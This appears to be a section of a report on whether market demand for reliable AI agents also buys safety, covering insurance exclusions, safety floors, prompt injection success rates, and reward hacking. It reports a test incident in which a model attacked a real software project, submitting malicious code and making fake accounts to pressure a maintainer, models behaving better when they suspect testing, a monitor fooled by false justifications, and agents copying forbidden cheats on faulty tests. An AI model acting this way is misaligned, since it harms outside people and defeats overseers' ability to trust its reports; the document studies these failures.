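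Insurers have since become more cautious. AI exclusions are spreading through both kinds of policy, and most clients haven't checked their cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, says they are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*). She has a commercial interest in this gap in cover, but *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) also describes insurers preparing to exclude AI.

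Cyber insurance may not cover losses caused by AI agents. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack, and that agents now raise new questions about when a policy should pay. For example, an agent that deletes a database using permissions its owner gave it has not clearly committed a hack. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) also expects disputes over the new exclusions.

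An exclusion gives a rich firm that knows about it a good reason to be more careful, because the firm must pay for its own failures. But a firm with $1 million in assets goes back to ignoring losses above that amount, and its victims can no longer collect from the insurer. A firm that doesn't know about the exclusion may be as careless as if it were insured.

#### Why severe failures are hard to insure

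Insurers can't easily tell a safe agent from a dangerous one. Cutting the severe failure rate from one in a million to one in 10 million lowers the fair premium in the example from $1 million to $100,000, but an insurer would need to see about 30 million tasks without a severe failure to confirm the lower rate.

Failures may also happen together, because many firms use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $10 million claim. It expects ten claims a year, totaling $100 million. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is less than 1 in 500. If one fault in a shared model causes them all, the insurer will have no claims in most years, but about one year in 100 all 1,000 firms will claim and it will owe $10 billion. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the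 bad year.

Some companies see an opportunity in this gap. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, has raised $10 million to monitor firms' agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Monitoring addresses Shavell's concern because it lets the insurer see how the agent behaves. But $10 million would pay for only one of the severe failures in the example, so such a company would need much more capital, backing from other insurers or a low limit on each claim.

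Trout thinks the largest risks need government intervention. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim. He proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic harm to third parties, preferably from a specialized insurer that the major AI developers own jointly. The developers would share one another's losses, so each would have a reason to monitor the others.

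### Safety floors and the price of assurance

Another approach is to require certain checks regardless of the firm's own calculation. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, expect markets to offer a cheap service for routine tasks and a more expensive one with stronger verification for critical tasks. They worry that safety could become a luxury good and that people with less money would have to rely on unverified agents.

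Suppose a seller charges $1 for an unchecked task and $6 for a checked one. The extra $5 is trivial for a $1,000 task but is half the value of a $10 task. The customer with the $10 task may also be less able to absorb a large loss. Choosing the unchecked service can still be reasonable when only the customer's own money is at risk, but if the agent could harm other people, the customer's willingness to pay is a poor guide to how much checking is needed.

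Tomašev and colleagues propose a minimum level of reliability for all users and "safety floors", which are mandatory checks for certain tasks, such as financial transactions and handling health data. A floor also protects careful sellers. Without one, a rival can skip the check and charge $5 less, and buyers who don't bear the harm save money by switching.

But a floor that covers too much wastes money. Requiring the $5 check on the steady agent would prevent only 10 cents of harm per task. The paper therefore recommends stricter controls for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a database or sending money. Suppose 2 percent of the risky agent's tasks involve such actions, and all its $10 million failures occur among them. Checking only those tasks costs 10 cents per task, averaged over all tasks, and prevents about $10 of expected harm per task. Even the firm with $1 million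 would avoid about $1 of its own expected losses per task, so it would have reason to run these checks even if no rule required it. Identifying the dangerous actions in advance can remove much of the conflict between the firm's interest and everyone else's.

The rule would still need enforcement, because a firm can classify a dangerous action as harmless or have a person approve it without reading it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a further safeguard for agents that delegate work to other agents. At set points in the chain of delegation, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a person for new authority. Victims could recover only as much as the assets and insurance of the company behind the agent would cover. If that company has $1 million and no insurance, the victims of a $10 million failure will bear $9 million of the loss.

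## Does demand for reliability also protect against attacks and wrong goals?

If customers' demand for reliable agents also made agents safe, governments would have much less to do. The hopeful argument runs like this:

1. Firms pay more for agents that fail less often.
2. Developers who want those customers work to make their agents more reliable.
3. The same work makes agents better at following rules, admitting failure and resisting attacks.
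4. Demand for reliability therefore pays for safety too.

Firms pay for reliability when they notice failures and bear the cost, and developers respond. Firms pay much less to prevent costs that fall on others, as in the example of the firm with $1 million. But even if every firm paid for all the harm it caused, the argument would still depend on reliability and safety improving together.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

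In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether models score better on safety simply by becoming more capable. They gave each of 26 chat models one capability score, which combined 12 ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as math, medicine and common sense. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score means safer behavior. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other.

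| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowing everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Coping with typos and reworded text (AdvGLUE) | 66% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by another model | −43% |
| Avoiding harmful behavior in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −50% |
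| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

(A jailbreak is a message meant to make a model ignore its safety training.)

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. The authors use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. But a high correlation supports the hopeful argument, because it means that more capable models also tend to do better on the safety property being measured. The correlations in the lower half of the table weaken that argument. With so few models, the −31 percent correlation for jailbreak resistance could be chance, but it gives no sign that more capable models resisted jailbreaks better.

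More capable models were better at identifying what was right, but they didn't behave more ethically and were more likely to flatter the user.

The study also affects how to read the reliability scores from Princeton. Across models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a 20.1 percent correlation. Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score to measure predictability, and predictability produced most of the rise in their overall score. If one agent succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and always reports 90 percent confidence, its average squared error, which the Brier score measures, is 0.09. For an agent that succeeds on 99 percent and always reports 99 percent confidence, the error is 0.0099, although neither agent can tell which tasks it will fail.

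These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models tested were no newer than Llama 3 and developers have since changed how they train. In the Princeton study, which partly updates these results, Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and better at following rules, but often less consistent. They didn't test deliberate attacks, which were among the weak points in 2024.

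### Prompt injection

Agents read emails, web pages and files that their owners didn't write. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in this material and hopes the agent will obey them as if they came from its owner. The hidden order to erase a telephone company's billing records was an example.

An agent's average success rate is a misleading measure of its resistance to attacks because the attacker chooses what the agent reads. Customers send difficult requests only occasionally, but an attacker keeps trying different requests to find one that makes the agent fail. If an agent resists each attempt with 99.9 percent probability (three nines) and the attempts are independent, the pass@k formula gives an attacker a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

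Attempts to attack an agent aren't really independent. An agent that has learned to ignore one trick may ignore a thousand variations of it. But an attacker who finds a trick that works can use it against every firm that uses the same agent.

An extra nine of resistance makes successful attacks more expensive. If each attempt costs one cent, a success costs the attacker $10 on average when 0.1 percent of attempts work, and $100 when 0.01 percent do. The increase would deter an attacker who stands to gain $50 but not one who stands to gain $1,000. Since firms give more valuable work to agents that do well on ordinary tasks, greater reliability can also make an agent a more attractive target.

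Some ways of improving reliability don't help against attacks. Taking the majority answer from three copies of an agent reduces random errors, but all three copies read the same hostile email. If the email independently fools each copy 90 percent of the time, the vote raises the attack's success rate to 97.2 percent. Retries also give the attacker more chances. Limiting what the agent may do and requiring confirmation before it changes anything are more useful because they reduce the damage from both accidents and attacks.

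#### Success rates in 2026

The largest of three 2026 tests was a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models, and 8,648 of them, or about 3 percent, worked. Every model was vulnerable. An attacker would need 139 independent attempts for an even chance of success against the most resistant model and 8 against the least resistant. Some strategies worked against models from several families and for 21 of the 41 harmful behaviors in the competition.

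*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes attacks on agents doing legal work, such as hidden instructions to send confidential emails to the wrong person. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested two coding agents on 30 cases with instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages.

| Test | Model | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Public competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
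| *DTap*, legal work | Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5% |
| *DTap*, legal work | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.3% |
| *DTap*, legal work | GPT-5.4 | 58.1% |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% |
| *AutoRedClaw* | GPT-5.4 | 23.3% |

These rates have different denominators, since the competition counted every attempt, good or bad, while *AutoRedClaw* counted how many of its 30 cases succeeded. GPT-5.4's rate was more than twice as high in one test as in another, so we can infer little from a single rate about how an agent would fare elsewhere. The tested models also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, and newer models may do better.

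An agent's reliability on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to its resistance to attacks. In *DTap*, 30.9 percent of attacks succeeded against OSS-120B, an open-weight model, about half the rate for GPT-5.4. The paper attributes this to OSS-120B's limited context, which made it overlook the hostile text. An agent that read its documents more thoroughly would do better work but would also find more of the hidden instructions.

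In *AutoRedClaw*, the agent that resisted more attacks completed 36.7 percent of its tasks under attack, compared with 70.0 percent for the other. The test can't show that better security made the agent less useful, because the agents used different models and software, and the difference in resistance was only two attacks out of 30, which could easily be chance. If better security does reduce usefulness, a buyer who sees only completed tasks will tend to choose the less secure agent.

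#### Whether buyers demand better

Suppose a firm compares two agents on 10,000 tasks. An ordinary failure costs $50 and a successful attack costs $100,000.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability on ordinary tasks | 99% | 99.9% |
| Attacks that succeed | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Cost of ordinary failures | $5,000 | $500 |
| Expected cost of each attempted attack | $500 | $8,500 |

Agent A is the better choice if the firm expects more than about one attempted attack in 18,000 tasks, or one every three months at 200 tasks a day. But if the firm tests both agents on past requests that contain no attacks, agent B will look far better. To choose well, the firm has to pay for a separate security test or rely on someone else's.

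Developers pay for security tests, which suggests they expect somebody to care about the results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. Gray Swan took 85 records of agents at work, inserted hostile instructions where a real attacker could have put them, and checked whether the model carried out the attacker's aim. The report warns against comparing the result with other models' scores because Gray Swan used an attacking program trained against Claude models. But buyers need such comparisons to reward the more secure seller.

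The public competition gives a reason to doubt that demand for resistance to attacks is strong. Developers were offering models that differed 17-fold in how often attacks worked, so customers evidently hadn't forced them all to meet a high standard. Customers may have chosen a less resistant model for good reasons, such as its price or ability, or used it only for work that exposed it to few attackers.

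### Reliable pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also do harm without an attacker. Rabanser and colleagues concede that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't want. They also warn that firms could use good reliability scores to justify deploying an agent too early.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI gave the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general-release models were off. The model also attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world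 harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 such edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. As in the 2024 benchmarks, knowing what was right did not ensure good behaviour.

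While attacking, the model often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file meant for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. The clearly invalid reasons always supported continuing the attack. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that favors completing tasks, but they say their evidence for the cause is indirect.

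If they are right, commercial demand could make the problem worse. Customers pay for completed tasks and value an agent that keeps looking for a way around obstacles, but that persistence is dangerous in an agent that doesn't respect limits.

#### Eight models in similar situations

The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also examined the models' written reasoning in the runs where the models stopped before doing so.

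| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
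| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same perfect record for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult. Later, more capable OpenAI models attempted deliveries in 7 and 32 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that greater ability to overcome obstacles may partly explain the increase. Making an agent better at difficult tasks can therefore make it more dangerous if only difficulty was holding it back. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because it stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

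The later Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognizing the test.

The usual way to prove reliability is to test an agent on many tasks and count the failures. Completing 299 test tasks without a failure supports a claim of 99 percent reliability only if the agent would behave the same way in ordinary use. If it behaves better whenever it suspects a test, even 3 million tasks without a failure could leave the real failure rate unknown.

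Reading the agent's reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem either. The paper reports that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed similar behavior by Mythos 5 in an internal incident, because the model's false justification would have made its actions look acceptable.

These findings show that a model can be very good at its assigned task and still do serious harm while pursuing it. But they all come from cybersecurity exercises with the models' usual cyber safeguards off, so they don't show how often an office agent would ignore its limits.

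### Paying for work that passes the check

Buyers usually pay for work that passes some check, such as an automated test or 24 hours without a complaint. An agent can sometimes pass the check without doing the work, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

Suppose two agents can each do 9,000 of 10,000 tasks. The honest agent hands the other 1,000 back to a person, who does them for $10 each. The cheating agent fakes those 1,000 results, and the buyer's check catches a fifth of them. The seller charges $1 for each task that passes the check, and each undetected fake costs the buyer $50.

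| | Honest agent | Cheating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent success rate | 90% | 98% |
| Seller's revenue | $9,000 | $9,800 |
| Tasks handed to a person | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Damage from undetected fakes | $0 | $40,000 |

The cheating agent appears to have gained 0.7 of a nine. Its seller earns $800 more, while the buyer loses an extra $32,800, including the higher fees. A penalty could remove the seller's incentive to cheat, but it has to be larger when the check catches fewer fakes. The seller must lose more than $4 on each fake caught if the check catches a fifth of them, and more than $99 if it catches one in 100.

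This can happen without the seller intending it. If a developer trains an agent to pass checks, or keeps the version that passes most often, cheating that the checks miss will raise the agent's score just as real skill does.

#### How cheating spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how a flawed check affects agents that work together. The agents had to solve programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. They could pass that test only by cheating in a way the instructions expressly forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or submit code that failed.

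In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Telling agents in a single sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted greatly increased cheating. Of 68 agents who worked alone and were given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who worked in teams without the sentence or any earlier work to look at.

Seeing a cheat succeed had an even larger effect. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had passed the check, 94 percent of them cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Catching the cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it, since even a rejected cheat showed the others how to do it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents who saw a teammate's cheat also cheated, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected.

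In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A firm that runs many agents on the same project could therefore have many failures from one cause, even if each agent rarely cheats when tested alone. This violates the assumption of independent errors behind voting and many reliability calculations.

In one experiment, a cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 of 80 when an honest agent posted a warning and 2 of 80 after two warnings. Once the check had accepted a cheat, however, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning. A firm would do better to remove rejected cheats from shared records and correct faulty tests quickly than to rely on agents to discourage one another.

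The experiments have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and many of the experiments used the same OpenAI model. Cheating also didn't always persist. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated when they moved to a second problem.

### Where demand and safety do coincide

Demand for reliability protects best against unsafe behavior that is also bad service. An agent that refunds the wrong amount, for example, breaks a rule and annoys its owner. In Princeton's tests, newer models broke far fewer rules and were much better calibrated, but they were hardly more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues think this pattern suggests that developers deliberately trained for rule-following and calibration.

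The tests show that these properties improved, but not whether customer demand was the reason. Developers may have wanted to please customers, but they also have safety staff, regulators and reputations to consider.

Claude Opus 5.5 is the best example of a commercial model that is both capable and well behaved. In Vaid's experiments, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, which lets a customer correct the test. Strong performance therefore doesn't require cheating. But Opus 5.5 was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites other research in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

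Safety concerns can also delay products that would earn money. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

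This is evidence that companies sometimes put safety ahead of speed, but not that customers made them do it. Employees with direct knowledge of the models told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety. They also described training methods that make models more capable but teach them to game their rewards, as one would expect if developers reward apparent success.

One proposal is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies that build them. That could prevent outsiders from misusing them, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The proposal would also weaken whatever protection demand provides, because customers can't test, compare or refuse to buy a model that only its developer uses.
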